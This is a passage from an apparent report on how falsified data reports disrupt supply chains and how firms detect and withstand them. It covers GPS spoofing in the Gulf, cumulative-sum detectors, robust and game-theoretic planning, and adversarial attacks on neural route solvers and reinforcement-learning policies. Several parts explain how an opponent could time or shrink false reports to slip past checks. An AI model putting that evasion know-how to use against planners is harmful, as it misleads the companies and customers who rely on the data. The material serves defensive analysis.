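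An outage, which the variance formula doesn't describe, can spread disruption through a supply network in every direction. Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2025), in *Inventory Consensus Control in Supply Chain Networks using Dissipativity-Based Control*, call this kind of spread the ripple effect and distinguish it from the bullwhip effect. Here, the missing orders upset the manufacturer's schedule upstream and leave customers without goods downstream.

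### Short-lived shocks and repeated lies

Variance averages swings over a long period, so it can hide a short shock. *Mitigating Transient Bullwhip Effects Under Imperfect Demand Forecasts* (Li and Dörfler, 2024) illustrates this with two patterns of orders that follow the same change in demand. One jumps high and settles quickly, while the other has a lower peak and takes longer to settle. The first scores better on a standard measure based on total squared swings, even though its peak may be more than the warehouse or its lorries can handle.

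Li and Dörfler propose measuring the peak instead. An analyst sets limits on how far demand can stray from its average and how wrong the forecast can be, then finds the largest departure from normal orders that any disturbance within those limits could cause. They use control theory, the mathematics of systems that correct themselves, to calculate an ordering rule that minimizes an upper bound on this peak.

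The 20 false sales leave the warehouse with 380 units at the start of day eight instead of the usual 200. If it has room for only 300, it has to store the other 80 elsewhere, and the figure of 3.88 doesn't show that.

Steady orders can also hide large swings in stock. Li and Dörfler designed their rule to keep orders steady, which leaves stock to absorb forecast errors. When they simulated it over 1,000 periods, larger errors barely changed the biggest swing in orders but greatly increased the biggest swing in stock. The simulation covers a single company and draws its disturbances at random, so it probably understates what a deliberate opponent could do.

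An opponent can choose when to send false reports, and the timing can affect how far the disruption spreads. Helbing and Lämmer write in *Supply and Production Networks* that a supply chain has natural rhythms, much like a set of springs. Disturbances that repeat at close to those rhythms can grow from one supplier to the next, even if each supplier would settle down after a single shock. They also find that the layout of a network can itself cause growing oscillations, so testing each company separately is not enough.

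The warehouse has a weakness of this kind. Suppose an intruder alternates between overstating sales by 20 for five days and understating them by 20 for the next five. After the first reversal, each day's false report and the one dropping out of the average err in opposite directions, so the error in the warehouse's orders is 1.8 × 20 + 0.8 × 20 = 52 units, compared with 36 when the false report is constant. At the manufacturer, the formula gives a swing of 135 units on a normal order of 100. Because the reports average out to the true figure over every ten days, a check on monthly totals would not reveal the manipulation.

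### Simulating a real network

A real network has many products, and each company has its own ordering rule, minimum order and capacity. Petropoulos and colleagues describe simulation as the practical approach when limits like these make the simple formulas unreliable.

The basic method is to simulate the same history twice. In the first run, the analyst feeds recorded demand through each company's actual rules and delivery times, and checks that the simulated orders resemble the real ones. In the second, the analyst changes one report and keeps everything else the same, including any random delays. The difference between the runs is the damage done by the false report. Useful measures are the largest order, the largest stock, lost sales, cost, and the time each stage takes to return within its set limits.

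Public software can save some of the work. *Deepbullwhip* (2026) is an open-source simulator for multi-stage chains, and Welikala and colleagues have published a supply network simulator with several standard ordering rules. A sensible first test is whether the simulator reproduces the running example's orders of 136, 165 and 217. If an LLM agent places any of the orders, the simulation should include that agent, because such agents can add instability in the Beer Game, a tabletop exercise that teaches supply chain dynamics.

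The analyst then has to search for a damaging false report by varying its size, direction, duration and starting day. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) gave false price forecasts to planning systems that schedule industrial production around changing energy prices. The damage depended more on the direction of the changes than on their size, so an analyst who adds random errors to the data could miss the worst case.

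Kortmann and Cramer also found that when the false forecasts stayed close enough to the true ones that a person would struggle to notice, flexible scheduling kept about 90% of its financial advantage over running the plant at a constant rate. A small falsification therefore does not always cause a large loss. But they did not study a chain of companies that each react to the previous one's orders, which is where the error of 20 grew to 117.

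### Where the simple model misleads

**Capacity limits.** The formula assumes that suppliers can deliver whatever a planner orders. If the manufacturer can send the warehouse only 120 units a day, it ships 600 of the 680 units on time and the other 80 a few days late. This lowers the peak, but the false orders may use capacity that other customers need. Chen and colleagues explain that buyers who expect rationing often inflate their orders to get a larger share, so a false rise in demand can cause real competition for stock.

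In *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs*, Chen and Samroengraja (2004) modelled a factory with limited capacity that supplies several shops and can save on transport by sending larger loads. They found that steadying the factory's orders, as is usually advised, does not necessarily lower total costs. An estimate of damage should therefore be given in money and lost sales, with the variance ratio as an intermediate step.

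A warehouse that orders only in batches of 500 can't order 36 extra units a day. The false sales may have no effect or may bring forward an entire batch, depending on how close the warehouse was to placing its next order. The supplier is used to seeing one large order followed by several days without any, which makes a small false report harder to spot. Simulations should start on different days of the ordering cycle, because a single run could show either result.

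**Shared demand data.** If every company can see final customers' demand, upstream planners don't have to infer it from orders. Under the example's settings, the variance ratio over three stages is about 17 with shared data and at least 58 without it. Chen and colleagues conclude that sharing reduces the bullwhip effect but does not eliminate it.

How much sharing data limits the effect of a false report depends on where the false figures enter. If the shared data includes the false sales, the errors in the three companies' orders are 36, 52 and 68 units, compared with 36, 65 and 117 without sharing. If the shared data comes from the shops' tills and only the warehouse's records are false, the manufacturer and the packaging maker keep their forecasts at 100, and the error stays at 36 for all three companies. An independent source of demand data is therefore more useful than another copy of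 the warehouse's figures.

The formula treats the delivery time L as fixed, but some planners update it from recent deliveries. *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (Michna, Disney and Nielsen, 2019) studies planners that use moving averages for both demand and delivery times, and Petropoulos and colleagues warn that forecasting delivery times can create large swings. If false notices raise the warehouse planner's estimate of delivery time from three days to five, its target rises from 400 units to 600, and it orders 200 extra units even though every sales figure is correct.

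Petropoulos and colleagues note that the bullwhip effect seems almost inevitable for individual products but may not appear in company-wide figures covering several months. A surplus of one product can offset a shortage of another, and the swings in the running example end within three weeks. The analyst needs daily records for each product to see these swings.

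## Checking data before the planner acts on it

A falsely reported sale does no harm until the planner places an order because of it, so a company can put checks between the incoming reports and the plan. It makes sense to check first who sent a report, then whether it is physically possible, whether independent sources agree with it, whether the figures have drifted over time, and finally whether a physical count matches the records. A computer can run the early checks on every report. Physical counts take staff time, so they can only happen occasionally.

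### Satellite interference in the Gulf

The war between Iran, the United States and Israel that began on 28 February 2026 filled shipping data with false positions. Ships find their position by satellite navigation, usually GPS. Jamming drowns out the signals with radio noise, while spoofing sends counterfeit signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. Two weeks into the war, Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* described supertankers that appeared to circle over dry land and container ships that seemed to drift through a nuclear power plant.

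A planner that accepts false ship positions could send lorries to meet a ship that is still a day away. Schuler (2026) reports in *Electronic Fog of War* that the analytics company Kpler had to filter false port calls and false crossings of the Strait of Hormuz out of its data.

The people who cause the interference may have no interest in planners. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told Scientific American he was quite certain Iran was doing the spoofing. *Why have 1,000 ships at times lost their GPS in the Mideast?* (Couronne and Malsang, 2026) reports that Gulf states jam signals along their own shores to ward off Iranian drones.

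Most counts of affected ships come from companies that sell tracking data. Lloyd's List's *GNSS interference incidents in the Middle East Gulf are on the rise* uses figures from Lloyd's List Intelligence, and Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* uses the company's own. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which issues security advice to merchant ships, gives an official count in an advisory (JMIC, 2026). The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) reports a later figure from a witness at a British parliamentary hearing.

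| Date in 2026 | Ships affected | Source of the count | Sells tracking data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours of the war | Nearly 1,100 | Windward | Yes |
| 7 March | 559 | Lloyd's List Intelligence, in Lloyd's List | Yes |
| 7 March | More than 1,650 | Windward | Yes |
| By 8 March | About 1,000, or half of those in the area | Kpler, in Couronne and Malsang | Yes |
| Mid-March | Several hundred | JMIC | No |
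| June | 970 a day | Lee Willcox-Jones of Satellite Applications Catapult, in The National | No |

Windward's figure for 7 March is three times that of Lloyd's List Intelligence. The two firms may differ in the area they cover, the types of ship they include and how far a position has to jump before they count it. Lloyd's List gives a total of 2,694 ships for the first eight days, but Kpler's figures imply that only about 2,000 were in the area, so the total probably counts some ships more than once. Willcox-Jones's figure of 970 ships in the Strait of Hormuz presumably includes ships waiting nearby, because only about 138 ships a day passed through the strait in 2025. The interference clearly affected hundreds of ships a day at its worst, and perhaps well over a thousand, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact number.

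JMIC called the interference sporadic and localised in mid-April, but by 12 November it was reporting an increase in the Gulf. A company that removed its checks in the spring would have needed them again.

### Proof of origin

An Iranian supertanker that appeared on several ship-tracking sites on 22 November may not exist, according to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026). The ship, called the Khat Shekan, was apparently loaded with crude oil for China, and the next day it seemed to have sailed past the American naval blockade. But it had no International Maritime Organization number, which a real ship keeps for its whole working life, and no record of any earlier voyage. Several other tracking services did not list it.

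Ships broadcast their identity, position and destination by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them, so a tracking site has to look up the ship elsewhere. A planning system can likewise refuse to act on messages from an unfamiliar supplier or carrier until the sender's name and number match a register that the sender can't edit.

For messages between companies, a digital signature gives stronger proof. The sender's computer uses a secret key to attach a code to each message, which lets the recipient's computer confirm that the key's holder sent the message and that nobody has altered it since. A signature or stamp on paper is weaker proof. JMIC's *Blockade Enforcement* (2026) tells ships near the blockade to have a signed or stamped letter from their agent at the next port, and says an e-mail is not enough. But criminals who pose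 as carriers already fake such documents, so staff should also phone the agent on a number they had before the letter arrived.

Proof of origin does not show that a message is true. The Amazon drivers who hung phones in trees used their own accounts. A supplier can sign a false stock report, and so can an intruder who takes over the supplier's computer.

### Physical plausibility

A plausibility check rejects reports that describe something impossible. On 11 May, about 120 ships appeared in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi. Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) reports that they were signalling speeds of nearly 50 knots without changing position, and that about a dozen others signalled more than 100 knots near the Oman-Emirates border. Checking positions against a map of the coastline and speeds against a limit would catch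 all of these signals.

JMIC produced its mid-March count this way, by looking for commercial ships that seemed to exceed 30 knots. The test takes little computation, but it misses any ship whose false position moves at a believable speed. On 10 March, ships off the Emirates appeared to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. The tracking site MarineTraffic identified these tracks as false by comparing them with the direction each ship reported it was pointing. That reading usually comes from a compass, which GPS spoofing does not affect.

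In a warehouse, the same kind of rule can reject a delivery larger than the lorry could carry, or sales that exceed the available stock. Another rule is that yesterday's closing stock, plus deliveries, minus sales, must equal today's closing stock. The 20 false sales a day from the running example pass both stock rules. The warehouse opens with 200 units, so it could have sold 120, and the software has deducted the false sales from the stock record, so the closing stock matches.

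### Agreement between independent sources

A ship's captain who doubts the GPS position can't check it against the AIS display, because AIS broadcasts the position supplied by the ship's own GPS receiver. Any GPS error will also appear on the AIS display and reach the shore stations and other ships that pick up the broadcast. Couronne and Malsang report that GPS also drives ships' clocks, radar systems and speed logs, so even radar may not be a fully independent check.

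JMIC recommends checking the GPS position against the distance to land measured by radar, the direction of visible landmarks and the depth of the water, because GPS spoofing doesn't affect these measurements. Zak Kassas, an electrical engineer at Ohio State University, has spent more than a decade developing receivers that navigate by other radio signals, such as those from phone masts and Starlink satellites. In a US military exercise with GPS jamming, his team steered a vehicle for nearly five kilometres using signals from phone masts, with a final error of a couple of metres.

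A company with several independent sources needs a rule for combining them. Averaging is a poor choice because one false report can move the average as far as its sender likes. If two sources report a shipment of 100 and 102 units and a third falsely reports 500, the average is 234, while the median, or middle value, is 102.

If the company has 2f + 1 sources and up to f of them are false, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest values, whatever the false sources report. At least f + 1 sources are honest, but when the values are sorted, only f come before the median and f after it. The honest values therefore can't all be lower than the median, and for the same reason they can't all be higher.

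Tolerating one false report requires three sources, and tolerating two requires five. Two sources can reveal a disagreement but not show which report is wrong. Even with enough sources, an opponent can still push the result as far as the highest or lowest honest report, so honest but inaccurate sources leave more room for manipulation.

The guarantee fails when sources depend on each other, because an opponent can then corrupt several of them with one action. Suppose a ship is 40 kilometres from port and a planner receives five reports of the distance. The ship's own message and two tracking sites put it at 10 kilometres, because all three rely on the same spoofed GPS receiver. The port's radar gives 41 and a pilot who can see the ship estimates 39. The median of the five reports is 10 kilometres. If the planner instead counts the three GPS reports as one source, it takes the median of 10,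 39 and 41, which is 39 kilometres and close to the true distance.

The same thing happens with accidental errors. If three independent sources are each wrong on one day in a hundred, the median can fail only when at least two are wrong on the same day, which happens about one day in 3,400. If two of the three copy the same feed, the median fails whenever that feed does, so it is wrong one day in a hundred, as often as a single source.

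The counts of affected ships show how easily a repeated figure can be mistaken for independent confirmation. Couronne and Malsang's article for the news agency AFP took its figure of about 1,000 from the tracking company Kpler. Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) gives the same figure and includes comments by Humphreys that also appear in the AFP article, so it is probably repeating Kpler's number. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* relies on a separate analysis by another tracking company, Starboard, but both companies work from AIS tracks.

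To check whether its data sources are independent, a company can trace each one back to the device or person that first recorded the figure, and ask what one stolen password or faulty device could change. Dispatch scans and invoices from the same warehouse software count as one source. Sales from the shops' tills count as another, as long as the warehouse software cannot edit them.

Sources also have to measure the same thing to be comparable. From 22 to 25 November, AIS tracking showed three commercial ships crossing the Strait of Hormuz without American help, while US naval data recorded 128 assisted crossings. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) explains that the figures cover different categories of traffic, so both could be right and their median would be meaningless. A planner that used only the AIS figure would have treated the strait as almost empty.

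### Drift over time

A small, steady lie can pass all of these checks if no independent source is available. A cumulative-sum detector looks for such lies by adding up small departures from normal. Each evening it calculates:

running total = yesterday's total + reported demand − normal demand − allowance (or zero, if that is negative)

The detector raises an alarm when the running total passes a threshold. The allowance absorbs ordinary variation, and resetting negative totals to zero stops a long quiet spell from hiding a later rise.

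In the running example, normal demand is 100 units a day. Suppose it now varies at random with a standard deviation of 10, so demand is between 90 and 110 on about two days in three. With an allowance of 5 and a threshold of 50, 20 false sales a day add an average of 15 to the running total. At that rate, the total reaches 60 on day four and passes the threshold. By then the planner has ordered 136 units a day instead of 100, or 144 units too many.

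A lie of 5 units a day is much harder to detect because the allowance cancels it out. The alarm goes off only when a run of busy days pushes the total over the threshold, which takes 38 days on average. By then, the earlier formula for the surplus, e × (L + d), gives 5 × (4 + 38) = 210 units, which is more than the larger lie causes because the smaller one lasts longer.

Published tables confirm both delays. They measure everything in standard deviations, so the allowance becomes 0.5, the threshold 5, and the two lies 2 and 0.5. For these settings, the statistics software company SAS gives average delays of 4.01 and 38.0 days. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance* gives the same figures, but JMP is a SAS subsidiary, so it is not an ideal second source. The JMP table also covers a simpler alarm that goes off only when a single day's figure is more than three standard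 deviations from normal.

| Detector | Average days between false alarms | Days to detect 20 false sales a day | Surplus by then | Days to detect 5 false sales a day | Surplus by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single day more than 30 units from normal | 370 | 6.3 | 206 | 155 | 795 |
| Allowance 5, threshold 50 | 465 | 4.0 | 144 | 38 | 210 |
| Allowance 5, threshold 60 | 1,277 | 4.7 | 168 | 51 | 277 |
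| Allowance 2.5, threshold 80 | 368 | 5.2 | 184 | 29 | 164 |

The false-alarm figures apply when the company also checks for understated sales, which requires a second running total for falls in demand. A detector for rises only, with an allowance of 5 and a threshold of 50, gives a false alarm every 931 days on average.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends an allowance of half the shift that the detector is meant to find, which is 2.5 for a lie of 5 units. In the table, the detector with this setting finds the small lie nine days sooner but the large one a day later. A company should therefore choose its settings based on which lie would cost it more, though an opponent who learns the settings can still choose a smaller lie.

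#### False alarms

At a rate of one false alarm per product every 465 days, a warehouse with 10,000 products would get about 21 a day. Staff who spend every morning on false alarms will soon stop investigating alarms properly. Raising the threshold to 60 cuts the number to about eight a day, but leads to a larger surplus when the data really has been falsified. Another option is to keep the lower threshold for expensive or perishable products and use the higher one for the rest.

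Actual sales may produce more false alarms than the tables suggest, because the tables assume that the company knows the true average and that each day's demand is independent of the previous day's. But demand rises before holidays and stays high during promotions. iTeh Standards' *Control charts*, a summary of the international standard for these detectors, lists such dependence between readings as a situation that needs special treatment.

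The remedy is to compare each day's sales with a forecast that already includes weekends and promotions. That forecast should come from an independent source or from records that staff have already verified, because if the false sales also feed it, the detector can miss them. Suppose the forecast is the average of the previous five days' reported sales. The reported 120 units look 20 too high on the first day, 16 too high on the second and 12 on the third, and by the sixth they look normal. Without random variation, the running total peaks at 36 and never reaches 50.

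#### Real shocks that look like lies

The detector responds to any change in the figures, true or false. If a competitor closes and the warehouse gains 20 genuine sales a day, it also raises the alarm after four days.

The Gulf is an extreme case because accurate reports looked least believable there when false positions were most common. In mid-March, JMIC's tracking data showed three cargo ships crossing the Strait of Hormuz in a day, compared with the usual 138. The data missed ships that had turned AIS off, but traffic really had collapsed. A planner that automatically discarded any figure so far from normal would have kept expecting deliveries through a strait that ships were avoiding.

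An alarm should therefore start an investigation rather than delete the data. The quickest test is to compare the data with an independent source. If the shops' tills also show 120 sales a day, the rise is probably real, though an opponent may have caused it by spreading a rumour. If the tills still show 100, the warehouse's figures are wrong.

### Physical counts

A physical count compares the goods on the shelf with the number in the stock record. It is particularly good at finding small false entries because ordinary swings in demand do not affect the comparison. If customers buy 115 units instead of the usual 100, the shelf and the record both fall by 115, whereas a false sale reduces only the record.

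With 5 false sales a day, staff who count the stock after two weeks will find 70 more units than the record shows. By then the planner has ordered 90 units too many, compared with 210 if the company waits for the detector. Theft, damage and scanning errors also cause differences, so staff need to know how large those differences usually are. A gap that grows by about the same amount every two weeks deserves attention even if each count is within the normal range.

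An opponent who knows the counting schedule can correct the record the night before a count. Counts should therefore take place on unpredictable days, and the people who do them should not see the expected figure or have permission to edit it. Correcting the stock record does not remove the false sales from the sales history. Somebody has to mark them as false there, or the company will use them the next time it retrains its forecasting model.

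### What to do when data fails a check

**The planner should hold the last good value.** If planner A in the earlier shop example had kept its last figure for goods on the way when the report went blank, it would have ordered the usual 100 units instead of 300. When a cumulative-sum detector raises an alarm, yesterday's figure may already be false. The company should go back to the forecast from the last day the detector's running total was zero, since that day is a better estimate of when the trouble began.

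A value held fixed during an investigation needs an end date. Suppose the alarm comes on day four of the 20-unit rise and staff fix the order at 100 units a day while they investigate. If the rise was false, the surplus stops growing. If it was real, the warehouse is selling 120 units a day and replacing only 100, but it has already ordered some extra stock and can hold the order for five days without losing a sale. Holding it for a sixth day would leave the warehouse 16 units short on day 13.

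The planner can keep using an old figure but **widen its uncertainty**. Lloyd's List reports that interference in early March typically lasted seven to eight hours at a time. In eight hours, a ship capable of 15 knots could have stayed at its last trusted position or moved up to 120 nautical miles from it. A port planner could therefore allow for an arrival up to eight hours late and avoid booking lorries for a particular hour.

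Using wider ranges for doubtful data can cause a company to buy too much stock. Many planners respond to uncertainty by adding safety stock, so an opponent could trigger the extra purchases just by making the data look unreliable. Before using wider ranges, the company should simulate how they change its orders.

If a held value expires before an independent source has confirmed or refuted the suspect data, the planner should hand the decision to a person or to a fallback mode that does not need that data. The people who take over need a usable alternative and practice in using it. According to The National, shipping companies are telling captains to retrain in basic navigation, and Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has urged ships to make sure they can navigate without GPS.

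Staff may also need permission to use substitute sources of data. Many ships' receivers are about 15 years out of date, and a modern tablet can pick up more satellite signals. But Humphreys told Scientific American that if a crew relied on an unapproved device and had a collision, the insurer probably wouldn't pay. A company should get its insurers and auditors to approve these sources before staff need them.

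## Making plans that hold up against an opponent who adapts

Data checks will miss some false reports and can't stop anyone from blocking a road, so a plan has to work even when some of its inputs are wrong or an opponent has learned the company's habits. Robust optimisation adds enough slack to cover a chosen number of bad inputs. Game-theoretic planning makes the company's choices hard to predict. Adversarial training trains a learned planner on deliberately difficult cases so that it handles them better.

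### Robust optimisation

An ordinary solver treats every input as exact. Robust optimisation gives each input a range and looks for the cheapest plan that still works at the bad end of those ranges. A plan that assumes every input is at its worst is usually very expensive, so Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a limit, written Γ (gamma), on how many inputs can be wrong at once. For a company with several suppliers, the rule is:

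promised deliveries − the Γ largest possible shortfalls ≥ demand

The hypothetical grocery distribution centre ships 20,000 chilled cases a day. Suppose ten suppliers each promise 2,000 cases, and any of them might deliver up to 500 fewer. If Γ is 0, the company buys no reserve. If Γ is 2, it buys 1,000 extra cases, and if Γ is 10, it buys 5,000. If each unneeded case costs £2, the reserve costs £2,000 on a normal day when Γ is 2 and £10,000 when Γ is 10.

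The solver can also choose how much to buy from each supplier. If every supplier might fall short by a quarter, buying half the food from one of them risks a shortfall of 2,500 cases from that supplier alone, which favors spreading the orders. A mathematical rewriting turns the rule into a few extra constraints, so a conventional solver can handle it without testing every combination of failures.

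A small Γ is often enough for accidents. If each supplier independently falls short on one day in 20, more than two will fall short together on about one day in 87. But suppose four of the suppliers send their delivery notices through the same online platform. An opponent with one stolen password can falsify all four suppliers' notices, leaving the centre 2,000 cases short with only 1,000 in reserve. To cover this, the company has to treat the platform as a single input with a possible shortfall of 2,000 cases, and the reserve then costs at least £4,000 a day. When robust optimisation fails, it is typically because someone based Γ or the ranges on past accidents.

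### A game with two routes

A robust plan is still fixed, so an opponent can learn it. Suppose a lorry takes 10 hours by route A and 14 hours by route B, and blocking either route adds 20 hours. The opponent can block one route but has to choose it before the lorry leaves.

| Company's plan | Hours if A is blocked | Hours if B is blocked | Hours with no block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 30 | 10 | 10 |
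| Always B | 14 | 34 | 14 |
| Each route half the time, at random | 22 on average | 22 on average | 12 on average |

Robust optimisation with one block allowed would choose "always A", because its worst case of 30 hours is shorter than 34. An opponent who has watched a few trips will then block A every time. Choosing the route at random brings the average down to 22 hours, whichever route the opponent blocks.

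To see why an equal split is best, let p be the share of trips that use A. The average time is 14 + 16p hours if the opponent blocks A and 34 − 24p if the opponent blocks B. Raising p increases the first figure and lowering it increases the second, so the worst case is shortest when the two are equal, which happens when p is one half. The split is even only because a block adds 20 hours on both routes. If a block on B added 10 hours instead, the company should use A for a third of its trips, and the average would be a little over 19 hours.

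The opponent's best mixture is to block A on 60% of trips. Both routes then average 22 hours, so the company gains nothing by changing its plan. The two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

The choice has to be random and stay secret until the lorry leaves. If a dispatcher alternates between A and B, an opponent who spots the pattern can block every trip. The average is then 32 hours, which is worse than always taking A.

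When nobody attacks, a random equal split takes two hours longer per trip on average than always taking A. If an opponent who knows the plan blocks a share r of trips, always taking A takes 10 + 20r hours on average and the equal split takes 12 + 10r. These are equal when r is 0.2, so the equal split is faster only if the opponent blocks more than one trip in five. A compromise, such as using A three-quarters of the time, is never faster than both of the other plans.

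Game-theoretic planning can fail when the average is the wrong thing to minimise. A load that spoils after 32 hours will always survive on route A, but choosing the route at random sometimes leads to a 34-hour trip. The planning can also fail if the company misjudges the opponent. If the opponent can block both routes, choosing at random takes 32 hours on average, while always using route A takes 30.

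### Contested route planning on real maps

A real road network has far too many routes to list in a table. Jakub Černý, Garud Iyengar and Christian Kroer of Columbia University address this in *Contested Route Planning*, using a model they developed with the US Office of Naval Research. Blue has to drive from one point on a road map to another, and Red chooses which stretches of road to attack. Each stretch has a travel time, a price that Red pays to attack it and a penalty for Blue if it drives there after an attack. Red has a fixed budget, both sides choose at the same time, and Blue tries to minimise:

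cost = travel times along the route + penalties for the attacked stretches on it

The two-route game is a very small example in which each route is a single stretch, the penalty is 20 hours, and Red can make only one attack.

Finding the equilibrium is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large map. The researchers use an algorithm called double oracle, which starts with a few routes and attacks and adds more only when they help one side. In the two-route game, it might start with route A and a block on A. Blue's best reply is route B, and Red's best reply to that is to block B, so the algorithm adds both. It then finds the equal split and stops, because neither side can improve.

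On a real map, Blue can find its best reply with an ordinary shortest-route calculation in which each stretch's length includes the penalty Blue can expect there. Red's best reply is harder to compute, because Red has to find the most damaging set of attacks its resources allow.

The researchers tested three journeys, two in southern California and one near the front line in eastern Ukraine, with Red budgets from one to six. The largest map, with 158,676 stretches of road, took 84 seconds to solve at the highest budget, while the Ukrainian map took less than three seconds. The researchers assumed that an attack destroys the vehicle half the time on a bridge or elevated road and one time in five elsewhere. The table gives the vehicle's chance of getting through when Red has a budget of six, enough for about five or six attacks on a predictable route.

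| Journey | Fastest route | Fixed route chosen to reduce dangerous attacks | Random choice from the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar to Carlsbad | 3% | 10% | 70% |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad | 2% | 2% (no improvement found) | 29% |
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York | 8% | 20% | 71% |

The fixed routes do so badly partly because the simulated Red knows exactly where Blue will drive and puts every attack there. That assumption is reasonable for a supply run that takes the same road each day but too pessimistic for a single trip. The chances of destruction are also assumptions, and nobody drove the routes. The results are good evidence that predictable routes are dangerous, but the size of the improvement depends on these assumptions.

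Randomising helps little on the journey from Twentynine Palms, where the road network is sparse. With a budget of two, Red could make Blue face an attack on a bridge or elevated road about 99% of the time. Random choices don't help when every route crosses the same bridge, and the only remedy is to invest in a spare route.

Misjudging Red's budget also made plans less likely to succeed. On the Miramar journey, a plan made for a budget of one got through 38% of the time against a budget of six, compared with 70% for a plan made for six. Overestimating the budget also hurt. The plan made for six got through only 57% of the time against a budget of three, compared with 85% for the right plan. The plan made for three got through at least 72% of the time against every budget. A company that doesn't know its opponent's strength should therefore test several plans against a range of opponents before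 choosing one.

### Adversarial training for route planners

Some newer route planners are neural networks that have learned to produce good routes quickly. Adversarial training tries to find the model settings that minimise:

average, over ordinary problems, of the worst cost after any permitted change to the problem

The trainer takes an ordinary delivery problem and changes it, for example by moving the stops, to make the current model do as badly as possible. The model then trains on the changed problem, and the process repeats.

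Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of testing to neural solvers in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*. They added five stops to problems with 20 stops, in positions that let them work out the new best route exactly. One model then returned routes more than 2% longer than the best. A simple rule of thumb does about as well on ordinary problems, so the model had lost much of its advantage.

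They also tested a model that judges whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Changing 0.2% of the terms made it miss more than half of the sets that can, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Adversarial training raised the model's accuracy under attack only from 50% to 54% on the smaller problems.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, obtained much better results. They start with three copies of a trained model and create problems that are hard for each copy, as well as problems that are hard for whichever copy is currently best. A small additional network selects which copies train on which problems. In use, all three copies solve each problem and the system keeps the shortest route. The table shows how much longer each method's routes were than the best possible ones on the same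 altered problems.

| Method | 100 stops, ordinary | 100 stops, altered | 200 stops, ordinary | 200 stops, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.14% | 35.8% | 0.74% | 63.5% |
| One model with plain adversarial training | 0.37% | 0.39% | 2.15% | 1.25% |
| Three models trained together | 0.12% | 0.24% | 0.61% | 0.95% |
| LKH3, a conventional program | 0.00% | 0.002% | 0.00% | 0.005% |

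Plain adversarial training nearly eliminated the large errors but made ordinary routes worse. Training three models together avoided that problem. Three copies with plain adversarial training still produced routes that were 0.26% too long on ordinary problems with 100 stops, so the improvement does not come just from having three models. Training the models together increases the computing needed for training and about triples the computing needed when the system is in use.

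These figures don't show what a false address would do to a depot. Zhou and colleagues did not require the changes to be small, and they point out that their "attacker" is a way of finding difficult problems and need not represent a real person. The lorry also has to visit the altered stops, so a real attack of this kind would involve customers placing genuine orders in awkward places. A false address, by contrast, would send the lorry to the wrong place even if the planner found the perfect route.

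The conventional program's results are the most reassuring in the table. It was slower than the three models, especially when the lorries had limited capacity. In that case, it took 23 minutes to solve 1,000 altered problems with 100 stops, while the models took about 20 seconds. Most depots can probably wait that long for a daily plan. A company that needs a learned planner for speed could still use a conventional one to check its routes.

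Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, found similar weaknesses in models that balance several goals, such as cost and delivery time. Models trained on evenly spread stops fell further behind a conventional solver as the stops in the test problems became more clustered. Real customers cluster in towns, so a company could run into this weakness without any opponent. The researchers' defence mixes ordinary and difficult problems in training and searches for the balance of goals that the model currently handles worst. It improved results on difficult and unfamiliar problems.

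### Policies that run close to a safety limit

Suppose a learned policy earns more by holding more stock, but may overfill a cold store on no more than 1% of days on average. A policy that overfills it on only 0.5% of days could earn more by switching to a bolder policy some of the time until it reached 1%, so the most profitable policy uses the whole allowance. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves this for problems in which breaking the limit would bring a higher reward. A false stock report that makes the most profitable policy slightly bolder is therefore enough to push it over the limit.

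Researchers tested the idea on simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots that earned rewards for moving quickly while staying within limits. Small changes to what one car observed raised its average penalty for breaking the limits from 0.16 to 184. Its reward also rose, from 561 to 625, because the false observations were chosen to make the car go faster. A similar attack on a planning system could improve sales while overfilling the warehouse. A manager who watched only sales would think the system was doing well, so the company has to monitor limits such as warehouse capacity separately.

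Adversarial training cut the car's penalty under attack to less than 0.1, but it also cut the car's normal reward by about 10%. The loss was larger in other tasks, and one drone lost 56% of its normal reward. The mathematics also suggests avoiding policies that react sharply to small changes in their inputs and keeping some distance from the limit. For example, the stock planner could train with a limit of 0.5% when the real limit is 1%. Operations-research methods that check a model's actions from outside are a separate safeguard.

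A policy that resists the attacks used in its training can also fail against a new one. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, show that an attacker can efficiently compute the best attack on any fixed policy, so defending against one known attack leads to a cycle of new attacks and new defences. They argue that the defender should assume the attacker will respond with the best possible attack, and choose the policy that performs best under that assumption. But if the attacker can falsify what the policy observes, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard. Stock planners face this case because they depend on reports. Data checks still help them by limiting the false reports an attacker can use.

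### The lack of tests on inventory planners

Planners that order stock have had very little adversarial testing. Most of the experiments above involve route puzzles or simulated robots, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes security research on reinforcement learning in general as comparatively limited.

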